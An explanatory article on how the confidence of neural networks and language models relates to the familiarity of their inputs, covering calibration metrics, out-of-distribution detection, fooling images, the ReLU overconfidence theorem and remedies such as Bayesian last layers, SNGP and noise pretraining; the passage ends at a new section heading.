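# Model confidence and the familiarity of inputs, in and out of distribution

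## What confidence, familiarity and "out of distribution" mean

Most neural networks that answer questions or label images also produce a number that can serve as an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers call this number the network's confidence. Users can act on high-confidence answers and check the rest, but this works only if confidence tracks reliability, which is how often the network answers that sort of input correctly. Confidence may instead track familiarity, which is how closely the input resembles the training data. Reliability and familiarity usually go together, since a network tends to be right about kinds of input that were common in training, but they can differ on inputs unlike the training data.

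OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist whom few people outside his field would know. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. In the research paper behind that account, which has the same title, an open-source model gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

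*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how many of the products that language models recommended to Amazon users were actually in the catalogue. As the products that users were looking for became less popular, the share of Mistral's recommendations that existed there dropped from 52.1% to 28.2%, and Claude's share dropped from half to 40%, but the average confidence that the models stated hardly changed.

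Other models' confidence does reflect how obscure a question is, at least in part. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024), ChatGPT answered 58% of questions about the parents of celebrities correctly, but only 13% when the questions were reversed to ask about a little-known parent's child. The share of answers on which it expressed uncertainty in words rose from 23% to 56%, while the share on which its token probabilities, explained below, indicated uncertainty rose from 39% to 93%. The two measures differed this much for the same model and questions, so the choice of measure matters a good deal.

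### Where the numbers come from

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. These intermediate numbers are called internal activations. A feature is a pattern in the activations that responds to something recognisable, such as a stripe or a surname. In a classifier, the last layer converts the activations into one raw score for each class, called a logit.

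The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total, so that the probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of that class. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities, though every class now scores ten points lower. Softmax keeps the differences between the scores and throws away their common level.

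That loss matters because the common level can carry information. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about rare diseases, separates the question of whether the leading candidate is correct from the question of whether any correct candidate is on the list. People often use the same score for both. In a test with scientific abstracts, the gap between the two highest scores was the better guide to whether the leading candidate was correct, but the worst of the three signals compared for judging whether any relevant abstract was present.

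A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property directly from a model's activations, such as whether the model's answer will be correct. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

### Four kinds of confidence

For an image classifier, confidence usually means the softmax probability of the winning class. A language model uses softmax to give each token in its vocabulary, a word or piece of a word, a probability of coming next. An answer often has several tokens, so researchers have to choose how to combine the token probabilities. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) averaged them in *Popular but Wrong*. Others use the likelihood of the whole sequence, with or without a correction for its length.

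Verbalized confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%". In a variant called P(True), the model is shown a proposed answer and asked for the probability that it is true.

Output consistency measures how concentrated a model's answers to one question are on a single answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, computed it for multiple-choice questions as

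$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where M is the number of options and H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, a measure of how spread out they are. Equal probabilities give 0, and certainty about one option gives 1. If a model puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others, the result is about 0.88, whether the favoured option is right or wrong. For open questions the usual method is to ask several times and count how often the answers agree. Three different dissertation titles for Kalai would count as very low output consistency, however assured the wording of each.

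The remaining kind is the output of a probe. In the same experiments, Yax and colleagues trained a probe, together with small adapters inside the model, to predict before the model answered what probability it would assign to the correct option. A sigmoid function mapped the probe's output to a value between 0 and 1.

These numbers are not interchangeable. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small models got between 16% and 29% right on a hard ten-option exam, and their average verbalized confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their average token probability on the same questions. Agreement between samples has a weakness too, because samples can agree on a wrong answer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that for four of the nine errors a DeepSeek model made, three further samples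 all gave the same wrong answer. There is also no settled ranking of the methods. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even when the answers stay the same.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. To check calibration, researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are correct. In a calibration plot, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers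 in each.

Discrimination is a different property, namely how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is the AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Elsewhere, an AUROC may instead measure separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a high value there does not by itself show that correct answers can be told apart from wrong ones.

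A model that gets 30% of questions right and always reports 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence is useless for choosing among its answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar result when it compared ten confidence methods on PopQA, a set of factual questions. A score computed from hidden activations had an ECE of 0.05 but an AUROC of 0.57 for separating correct from wrong answers, while the plain likelihood of the answer had an ECE of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.83. Rescaling the scores can often fix poor calibration, at least on questions like those used to fit the scale, but it can't improve the AUROC if it keeps the scores in the same order.

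Verbalized confidence sometimes barely varies. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to pick out the answer that a seventeen-year-old had written, and DeepSeek V4 stated an average confidence of 88.0 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5.2. A near-constant number carries little information about single answers. The information may still exist inside such a model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes that reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 for correctness on items where small models' verbalized confidence is near chance. Verbalized confidence can be far more informative in newer models. Meyer and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for two recent models on trivia questions, though with only 99 questions and eight or nine errors per model.

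Some studies report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a good score does not by itself prove good calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), five of fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence every time.

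### Familiarity, fluency and novelty

Some parts of an input can be more familiar to a model than others. The question "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" has a very familiar form, but the name is much rarer, and the training text may contain almost nothing that connects that name to a date.

Few people outside a model's developers can count how often something occurred in its training data, so researchers use indirect measures. Ni and colleagues separately measured the popularity of the person or work in the question, the popularity of the model's answer, and the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both. When the training data are available, researchers can instead measure how far a question is from them. Yax and colleagues turned each question into a vector that represents its meaning and took the average distance to the 100 nearest training questions.

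Such stand-ins for familiarity can mislead. Jiang and colleagues sorted patients by how common their disease is, but a rare disease may be famous and a more common one may be little written about. The eight small language models they tested ranked the right disease first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, while most of them did so in roughly 40% of less rare cases. However, a few well-known diseases dominated the less rare group. When every disease counted equally, the drop in accuracy shrank from 9–25-fold to 2–6-fold.

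Fluency is the ease with which a system processes an input. People have it too, and may take it as a sign of truth. For language models the usual measure is perplexity, which expresses how surprised the model is by a text on average:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

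A false sentence in ordinary prose can have low perplexity, and a model can write a language fluently without knowing much about the place where people speak it. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,064 questions about local culture, written from native sources in eleven language groups. The best of 21 models answered 67.9% correctly and the second best 55.1%, though such models write all these languages fluently.

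An input is novel if it contains something that the training data did not, whether or not the model represents it. If a network has no feature that responds to the new part, it may process the rest as usual and produce activations much like those for a familiar input.

### Two ways of being out of distribution

An input is out of distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. This can happen in several ways. For a network trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs, a pencil drawing of a cat is new in style, but "cat" is still the right label. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same. A photograph of a fox is new in category, which researchers call semantic shift. Neither label is right, but softmax still divides a total probability of 1 between "cat" and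 "dog".

Confidence should behave differently in these two cases. The network may often be right about the drawings, so its confidence should fall only as much as its accuracy does. It cannot be right about the foxes, so any high softmax probability on them is a mistake. A detector that rejects every unusual input would do well on the foxes but discard many correct answers about the drawings.

There is also concept shift, where the input looks the same but the right answer has changed. For example, an election can change the answer to a question about who holds some office. The question is as familiar as before, so its familiarity can't be used to detect the change.

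For a language model, "out of distribution" can mean unlike the original training text or unlike the data used to train its confidence. Yax and colleagues trained their models to predict their own accuracy on some subjects and tested them on others, such as philosophy and ophthalmology. The models' original training text very probably contained plenty about both, so these subjects were new only to the confidence training. Results about one kind of newness may not carry over to the other.

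### Uncertainty from lack of data and from noise

Confidence can be low even when the input is familiar. Suppose someone has tossed a coin twice and seen one head. The natural estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. After 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads, the estimate is still 50%. After two tosses, its standard error is about 35 percentage points, and more tosses could easily change it. After 10,000, the standard error is half a point, and the remaining uncertainty about the next toss comes from the randomness of the coin.

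Statisticians call uncertainty from lack of data epistemic and uncertainty from noise aleatoric. More observations of the same kind reduce the first but not the second. A probability of 0.5 can reflect either kind. A network trained on thousands of blurred photographs that could show a cat or a dog may still give 0.5 for another one, so low softmax confidence is poor evidence that an input is novel. High softmax confidence is also poor evidence that an input is familiar.

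### An example with 200 questions

A confidence score can look good even when it reflects only whether a question is familiar. For example, a model could answer 100 familiar questions and 100 unfamiliar ones, giving one confidence score to every familiar question and another to every unfamiliar one.

| Questions | Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 familiar | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| 100 unfamiliar | 40% | 40 | 60 |

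The model is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the answers at 90% are right and 40% of those at 40%. To compute the AUROC, we pair each of the 130 right answers with each of the 70 wrong ones, which makes 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 90 × 60 = 5,400 pairs. The two have equal confidence in 90 × 10 + 40 × 60 = 3,300 pairs, which count half. The AUROC is (5,400 + 1,650) / 9,100, or about 0.77.

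The AUROC of 0.77 comes entirely from the difference in confidence between the familiar and unfamiliar groups. Within each group, every answer has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. Labelling each input "familiar" or "unfamiliar" would work as well as the model's confidence, though most people would take 0.77 as a sign that the model has some idea which of its answers are right.

Now suppose the model assigns 70% confidence to its answers on fifty of the unfamiliar questions and gets 35 right, and assigns 10% to its answers on the other fifty and gets 5 right. Its average confidence in the group is still 40% and its calibration is still perfect, but the AUROC within the group rises to about 0.81. The model's confidence now helps distinguish individual right answers from wrong ones, which is impossible using only the familiarity of the group.

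Finally, suppose the model gives 90% confidence on all 200 questions, with the same answers as at the start. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero on the familiar questions and 50 points on the unfamiliar ones. Over the whole set the gap is 25 points, which doesn't describe either group, and a test with only familiar questions would show no gap.

Real systems can also fail in the opposite way to the first version of the example. On ultra-rare diseases, Jiang and colleagues found that verbalized confidence was much too high throughout, yet Qwen-32B's confidence still separated right from wrong diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.90. The benefit of this separation is limited because ranking answers by confidence doesn't make more of them correct. If 4.6% of a model's answers are right and a clinic accepts the most confident 10%, at most 46% of the accepted answers can be right.

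### Two claims to test

One claim is that a model's confidence follows the familiarity of the input. A testable version is that confidence rises with familiarity even among answers that are equally likely to be right, and that among equally familiar inputs, confidence is a poor indicator of whether an answer is right.

Ni and colleagues tested the first half by looking only at wrong answers, where accuracy is zero throughout. On questions about who performed a song, token-probability confidence was higher when the song and the wrong performer appeared together in more Wikipedia documents, with correlations of 0.66 for ChatGPT and 0.46 for Llama-3-8B. On questions about the birthplaces of basketball players, the relation almost disappeared, which they attribute to how rarely players and cities appear together.

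*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence against the second half of the claim. The model Gemma 3 12B judged simple visual differences. Among stimuli of about equal strength, confidence read from the answer logits still predicted which judgements were correct, a pattern absent from the 200-question model. Strength is not quite the same as familiarity, but if the pattern also held among equally familiar questions, it would be strong evidence against the claim.

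If confidence stayed the same as inputs became less familiar, that would also count against the claim that confidence tracks familiarity. The recommender result at the beginning is awkward for the claim because the models' stated confidence didn't change as the products became more obscure. Their confidence may have followed the form of the request, which remained familiar. But this explanation is useful only if we can say beforehand which part of the input should matter, since otherwise any result would fit the claim.

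The other claim is that familiarity predicts a model's accuracy only within the range of its training data. When the training text covered a subject often and was mostly right about it, familiarity is a fair guide to whether the model will be right. Outside that range, familiarity should be a weaker guide or a misleading one. The claim would be doubtful if familiarity predicted accuracy just as well on new subjects and new kinds of question, or if it already failed to do so on ordinary ones.

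Testing this requires cases where the familiar answer is wrong. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) created such cases by giving multiple-choice questions wrong options that were more popular than the right one. Models were right 45% of the time when they chose an option of low popularity, but only 3% of the time when they chose a very popular one. Their average token-probability confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. Much of the drop in accuracy comes from the design, because the popular options were often the wrong ones the researchers had added. On one question set, Llama-3-8B was about as accurate with popular wrong options (45.5%) as with unpopular ones (44.9%). The result is therefore better evidence that confidence did not indicate the errors than that popularity caused them.

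## Why a classifier can be confident far from its training data

Softmax always divides a total probability of 100% among the classes a network was trained on, even for an input like the fox, which belongs to none of them. Nothing in softmax forces an even split, which would at least serve as a warning. Training favors uneven splits, because every training image has one right label and the loss falls as the network puts more probability on it.

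An obvious fix is to add a class for "none of these". The difficulty is finding training examples for it, since they would have to represent everything outside the known classes. Researchers tried adding such a class more than a decade ago, after finding that classifiers could give near-certain labels to images that depicted nothing.

### Images evolved to fool a network

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used two networks that were standard at the time. LeNet, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, misclassified 0.94% of test digits. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, sorted pictures into 1,000 classes, and its top prediction was wrong 42.6% of the time.

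They then searched for images that these networks would label with high confidence. For each class, their evolutionary algorithm kept the image with the highest softmax probability so far. At each step it picked an image, changed it at random and ran the result through the network. If the new image scored higher for some class than the image kept for that class, it replaced that image. In one version, the algorithm started from random noise and changed pixels independently. In the other, a small formula computed each pixel from its coordinates, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

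| Network | Kind of image | Generations | Median softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | independent pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | regular patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | independent pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The 21.59% is the median confidence over 1,000 classes, but for 45 of them the search found static that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence. The 88.11% is close to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs.

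People would not recognise the objects in these images, but once they know the label, they can often find a feature that matches it. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. To get a high softmax probability for starfish, an image only needs some feature that separates starfish from the other 999 classes. Many of the patterned images repeated one element, and when the researchers erased the extra copies, confidence often fell slightly. If the network relied on an object's overall shape, the extra copies should have lowered its confidence.

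The search did worst on dogs and cats. ImageNet has many breeds, and a pattern that raises the logit for one spaniel probably raises it for another, so the two split the probability. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this explanation and one other, that the network was harder to fool about dogs and cats because it had seen more of them.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" describes retraining a digit classifier with an eleventh class for images that had been evolved to fool it. The network learned to reject those images, but another run of the evolutionary algorithm produced new ones that fooled it, and this continued through many rounds. Each retraining taught the network to reject the particular images it was trained on, but not everything that isn't a digit.

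These results show that it is easy to find nonsense images that a network classifies confidently, although the networks tested are now very old. They don't show how often a network will be confident about an unfamiliar image that nobody has optimised to make it confident.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for a large family of networks, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number produces a high-confidence prediction, so no clever search is needed to find such inputs.

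The proof starts from the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each unit in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies the ReLU. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the network only multiplies and adds, so every logit is a linear function of the input. When a unit switches, the linear functions change, so the network divides the input space into regions, with one set of linear functions in each.

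There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region can't come back to it. Now start at the all-zero input and move outwards in a straight line through some input x. The line can change regions only a limited number of times, and after the last change it stays in one region for ever. There, the logit for class k at the point αx is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

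where $v_k$ holds the weights for class k in that region, $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ is their weighted sum over the input, and $a_k$ is a constant. The gap between the two highest logits is then a constant plus something that grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on such gaps, so the top class ends up with a probability as close to 1 as one likes.

With two classes, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$. If the gap grows by 0.2 per unit of distance, the confidence is 55% at distance 1, 88% at distance 10 and over 99.99% at distance 50. The input at distance 50 provides no more evidence for the predicted class than the input at distance 1, and the confidence is higher only because the gap grows with distance.

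The theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or leaky ReLU, average or max pooling, and a linear output layer. It requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, since the gap between those two would never grow. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine normal training breaking this condition. "Almost any" input means any input except those in directions where the top classes tie exactly. The theorem also requires that inputs can grow without limit, and this condition causes the most trouble in practice.

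The theorem doesn't apply to most language models. Attention and layer normalisation, two standard parts of a transformer, are not piecewise linear, and the inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a chatbot is confident about a stranger's birthday.

For the networks it does cover, rescaling the output doesn't prevent high confidence far from the training data. Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing all logits by a constant, called the temperature. In the example above, a temperature of 10 would lower the confidence at distance 50 to 73%, but at distance 500 it would again be over 99.99%.

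The result does not hold for every classifier architecture. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which compute each logit as a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so every logit is close to zero far from all the examples, and softmax gives each class nearly the same probability.

### Real images have limits

Hein and colleagues state that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Pixel values are bounded, usually between 0 and 1, so there is a limit to how far an image can be from any given photograph.

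Researchers multiplied images of random noise by a constant and looked for the smallest multiplier that took a network to 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle), 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers). Most of the multiplied images were no longer valid because they had values above 1, so the researchers moved them back into the permitted range. The networks still gave over 95% confidence in 98.7% to 99.9% of cases.

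This result does little to confirm the theorem, which is about limits at infinity. With a multiplier of 8.1, nearly nine in ten pixel values would exceed the maximum and be set to full brightness, leaving an almost blank image. High confidence on such an image is still a real failure.

The same networks' confidences on unaltered images are a better guide to ordinary use. Almost none of the unfamiliar images below belonged to any of the trained classes.

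| Network trained on | Images shown | Average softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | new digits | 0.99 |
| | handwritten letters | 0.82 |
| | clothing | 0.65 |
| | grey photographs | 0.49 |
| | smoothed noise | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | new photographs, same classes | 0.95 |
| | photographs from CIFAR-100 | 0.76 |
| | house numbers | 0.80 |
| | smoothed noise | 0.83 |

The digit network's confidence fell steadily as the images looked less like digits, as it would if confidence followed familiarity. The photograph network did nearly the opposite. Among the unfamiliar images, it was most confident about noise, which looks least like photographs to a human. Both networks were less confident on every unfamiliar set than on their own kind of image, but 0.83 is still far above the 0.10 that an even split would give.

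### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks' predictions often drift towards one constant answer as inputs move away from the training data, and that this answer tends to be cautious. Their findings challenged the idea that networks usually become overconfident on strange inputs.

The constant is the best answer for a network that has to ignore its input. Formally, it is the single output f that gives the lowest average loss over the N training labels:

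$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

For an ordinary classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, that is 10% each. For a network that predicts a number together with a margin of error, it is roughly the average of the training values, with a wide margin.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets. Some had artificial changes, such as CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise or blur. Others had natural ones: ImageNet classes as sketches and artistic renditions, household objects in different visual styles, animals and objects of unfamiliar subtypes, skin lesions, and Amazon reviews. They used convolutional networks for the images and DistilBERT, a small language model, for the reviews. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a weak classifier to distinguish it from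 the training set. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier couldn't tell them apart, and 1 meant it always could. They then measured the average distance between the predictions and the constant answer. The easier the sets were to tell apart, the closer the predictions were to the constant answer. This held across datasets, architectures and three kinds of loss function.

Their explanation is that the signal from an unusual input weakens as it passes through the network. After training, each layer's weights respond mainly to a small number of directions, the ones that the training data used. An unusual input produces activations that partly miss those directions, so the next layer passes on a weaker signal. The signal weakens further at each layer, until the biases, which are the same for every input, make up most of the output. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the signal in the later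 layers did shrink as the researchers rotated digits further or added more noise to photographs. They also calculated the network's output with no signal at a late layer, and it closely matched the constant answer.

They also proved a version of this for simplified ReLU networks. This doesn't contradict Hein and colleagues' theorem, because the proof assumes that inputs have a length of at most 1, while the theorem is about inputs arbitrarily far from the training data.

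A classifier can become less confident, however, and still choose a label. Kang and colleagues set up a task in which a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because one class still ranks highest as its outputs drift towards 10% each. They trained another network to predict the points for each option. With ten classes, its constant answer is −3.5 points for any label (a 10% chance of gaining 1 point and a 90% chance of losing 4) and 0 for abstaining. As images became stranger, this network abstained more often and lost fewer points.

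The constant answer may not be cautious. If 95% of the scans in a hospital's training data were healthy, a classifier that reverted fully to the constant would assign "healthy" a 95% probability on any scan it couldn't process. Kang and colleagues mostly studied cases where the training classes were fairly balanced.

Their experiments were also limited to covariate shift. Under covariate shift, confidence should fall only as much as accuracy does, and closeness to the constant does not measure whether this happens.

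### When to expect which

Both accounts describe the same sum, a signal from the input plus a constant. Suppose the biases of a ten-class network favour no class, and a familiar image gives one class a logit of 6 and the rest 0. The confidence is 98%. If a strange image produces the same pattern at a quarter of the strength, the top logit is 1.5 and the confidence drops to 33%. At twice the strength, the confidence is over 99.99%.

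The network is therefore more likely to be cautious than confident on an input that stays within the usual range of values but only weakly activates its features, such as a blurred photograph or a sketch. But if a faulty sensor reports in grams what the training data had in kilograms, every value is a thousand times too large, and the ReLU argument for high confidence applies almost literally.

A classifier is also likely to be confident when an input has strong features of a known class but does not belong to it. Handwritten letters share strokes with digits, and the digit network's confidence on them was 0.82. Fooling images are the extreme case, because the search that produces them selects for those features. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial inputs, which people construct to mislead a network, do not follow the pattern they describe.

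An engineer could not have predicted from either account that a CIFAR-10 network would average 0.83 confidence on smoothed noise while an MNIST network averaged 0.46. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify when the drift will occur or how far it will go, so anyone who relies on it has to test it on the inputs they expect.

### Training on noise

One direct remedy is to include strange inputs in training and penalise confidence on them. Hein and colleagues did this with noise images. For each one, their method searches for the nearby image on which the network is most confident, and trains the network towards equal probabilities for all classes on that image.

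On CIFAR-10, this cut the average confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10 and on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary test images. The average on CIFAR-100 images, which are photographs of other objects, stayed at 0.76. Training on noise evidently lowers confidence on noise and on some images with unfamiliar structure, but a photograph of a new kind of object has the same textures and edges as the training photographs. The theorem also still applied. The multiplier needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 but remained finite.

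### A Bayesian last layer

The ReLU argument relies on a single set of weights, but many slightly different weights would fit the finite training data about as well. Their predictions are similar near the training data and differ more further away, so averaging them should lower the confidence there.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that it is enough to do this in the last layer. They replace its weights with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on the trained values. The logit gap for two classes then has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the confidence is approximately

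$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|}}, \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}s^2}}$$

Moving outwards increases both m and s. At large distances, both grow in proportion to distance, so z settles at a fixed value and the confidence stops rising. In the earlier example, the gap grew by 0.2 per unit of distance. The table adds a standard deviation that grows by 0.2 per unit, or by 1 per unit if the data left the weights much less certain.

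| Distance | One set of weights | Standard deviation 0.2 per unit | Standard deviation 1 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| 10 | 88% | 78% | 58% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 83% | 58% |
| Limit | 100% | 83% | 58% |

The confidence no longer tends to 100%, but it doesn't have to fall to 50% either. How low it goes depends on the spread of the weights, which depends partly on a setting the engineer chooses. A wider spread lowers confidence both far from the training data and near it, where the network may then be underconfident.

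The method takes little compute. The Laplace approximation estimates the spread from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, so an existing network needs no retraining. With the approximation above, the predicted class also stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Kristiadi and colleagues proved their limit only for two classes, but the method also worked in their experiments with more classes.

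The theorem does not address one weakness of a Bayesian last layer. The layer receives only the features that the earlier layers compute, so it can respond to an input's distance from the training data only where those features preserve that distance. If a fox produces the same features as a dog, then m and s are the same for both animals, and so is the confidence.

### Networks that preserve distance

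*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which tries to deal with this by changing the earlier layers as well as the output layer. Spectral normalisation limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input. In residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to its input, keeping that correction small enough also prevents different inputs from collapsing onto the same features. SNGP also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples.

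For each batch of data, training adjusts the weights as usual, rescales any layer that stretches its inputs too much, and then updates a matrix that records which directions in feature space the training data have covered. For a new input, the matrix gives low variance in well-covered directions and high variance elsewhere. This takes a single pass through the network, whereas an ensemble has to run several networks and compare their answers.

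A later paper on SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), separates two distances that a confidence score might reflect: the distance to the decision boundary, where the network rates two classes as equally likely, and the distance to the training data. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog is close to both if the training set contains similar photographs. A photograph of a fox may be far from the training data and still fall well on the dog side of the boundary. Softmax confidence depends on the distance to the boundary, while SNGP's confidence combines both distances.

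Distance awareness assumes that a classifier's answers get worse as inputs get farther from its training data. That holds for foxes but perhaps not for pencil drawings of cats, so making confidence follow distance more closely improves calibration only where less familiar inputs also lead to more errors.

### Overconfidence before any training

The remedies so far are based on the idea that overconfidence comes from training or architecture. In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) trace it to the network's random weights before training begins. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026, according to *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, a press release from KAIST, the Korean university where they work.

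An untrained ten-class network can be right only about 10% of the time, but Cheon and Paik found that such networks often gave one class a probability much higher than 10%, and favoured some classes over others only because of their random weights. To correct this, they first train the network on random noise with random labels, drawn afresh at every step so that there is nothing to memorise. The network does best on this task by giving each class 10%, so its confidence falls towards that level. This warm-up teaches the network the constant answer of Kang and colleagues before training on real data begins. Hein and colleagues instead mixed noise with the real data throughout training.

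The experiments used simple networks with two to six hidden layers of 256 units each, trained on 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 images. The warm-up reduced the expected calibration error at every combination of depth and data size, most of all in deep networks with little data. In ten six-layer networks trained on 4,000 images, average confidence exceeded accuracy without the warm-up (P < 0.001). With the warm-up, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero (P = 0.43), though ten networks are too few to rule out a small difference. The warmed-up networks were also better calibrated than other networks of equal accuracy, so the benefit wasn't just a side effect of better classification. On images of house numbers, which none of the networks were trained on, the warmed-up networks were less confident than the others, and their softmax confidence better separated house numbers from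 CIFAR-10 images.

That is good evidence that the warm-up helps small networks, but weaker evidence for the preprint's claim that random initialisation is *the* cause of overconfidence. The press release says only that it "may be a fundamental cause". All the networks without a warm-up started from random weights, yet Cheon and Paik found that miscalibration in these networks grew with depth and shrank with more data, so something that happens during training must also matter. House numbers were also the only unfamiliar images in the detection test, and Hein and colleagues had already found that training on noise worked well on house numbers but failed on photographs of new objects. Finally, the warm-up doesn't change the network's ReLU architecture, so its confidence should still approach 100% far enough from the training data.

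*On Mixup Training* (2019) places the problem later in training, describing ordinary networks as underconfident at the start and overconfident at the end. The two accounts may be compatible if confidence starts above chance, accuracy overtakes it during the first passes through the data, and confidence then overtakes accuracy again. But in that case the overconfidence at the end is not simply left over from the beginning. The paper's remedy, mixup, trains networks on blends of two images with labels blended in the same proportions, so the right output is often something like 70% cat and 30% dog. Networks trained this way were also less overconfident on random noise and unfamiliar images.

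*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) extends the later-in-training account of overconfidence to large models. It reports that models are better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning and gradually become overconfident, and that the early model's features contain information about uncertainty that later training removes. The proposed method uses one loss term to keep current predictions close to the early model's and another that draws on the structure of the early features. In tests on six datasets with eight models, including the language models Llama and Qwen, models trained this way were better calibrated than those trained with competing methods.

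Fine-tuning starts from already trained weights, so overconfidence that appears during fine-tuning can't come directly from random initialization. Cheon and Paik expect their warm-up to work in language models because these also output probability distributions, but they did not test it on one, citing the cost of training. The results for Llama and Qwen concern calibration, and a model can become better calibrated on ordinary inputs without becoming less confident on strange ones.

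## How out-of-distribution inputs are detected, and what the scores measure

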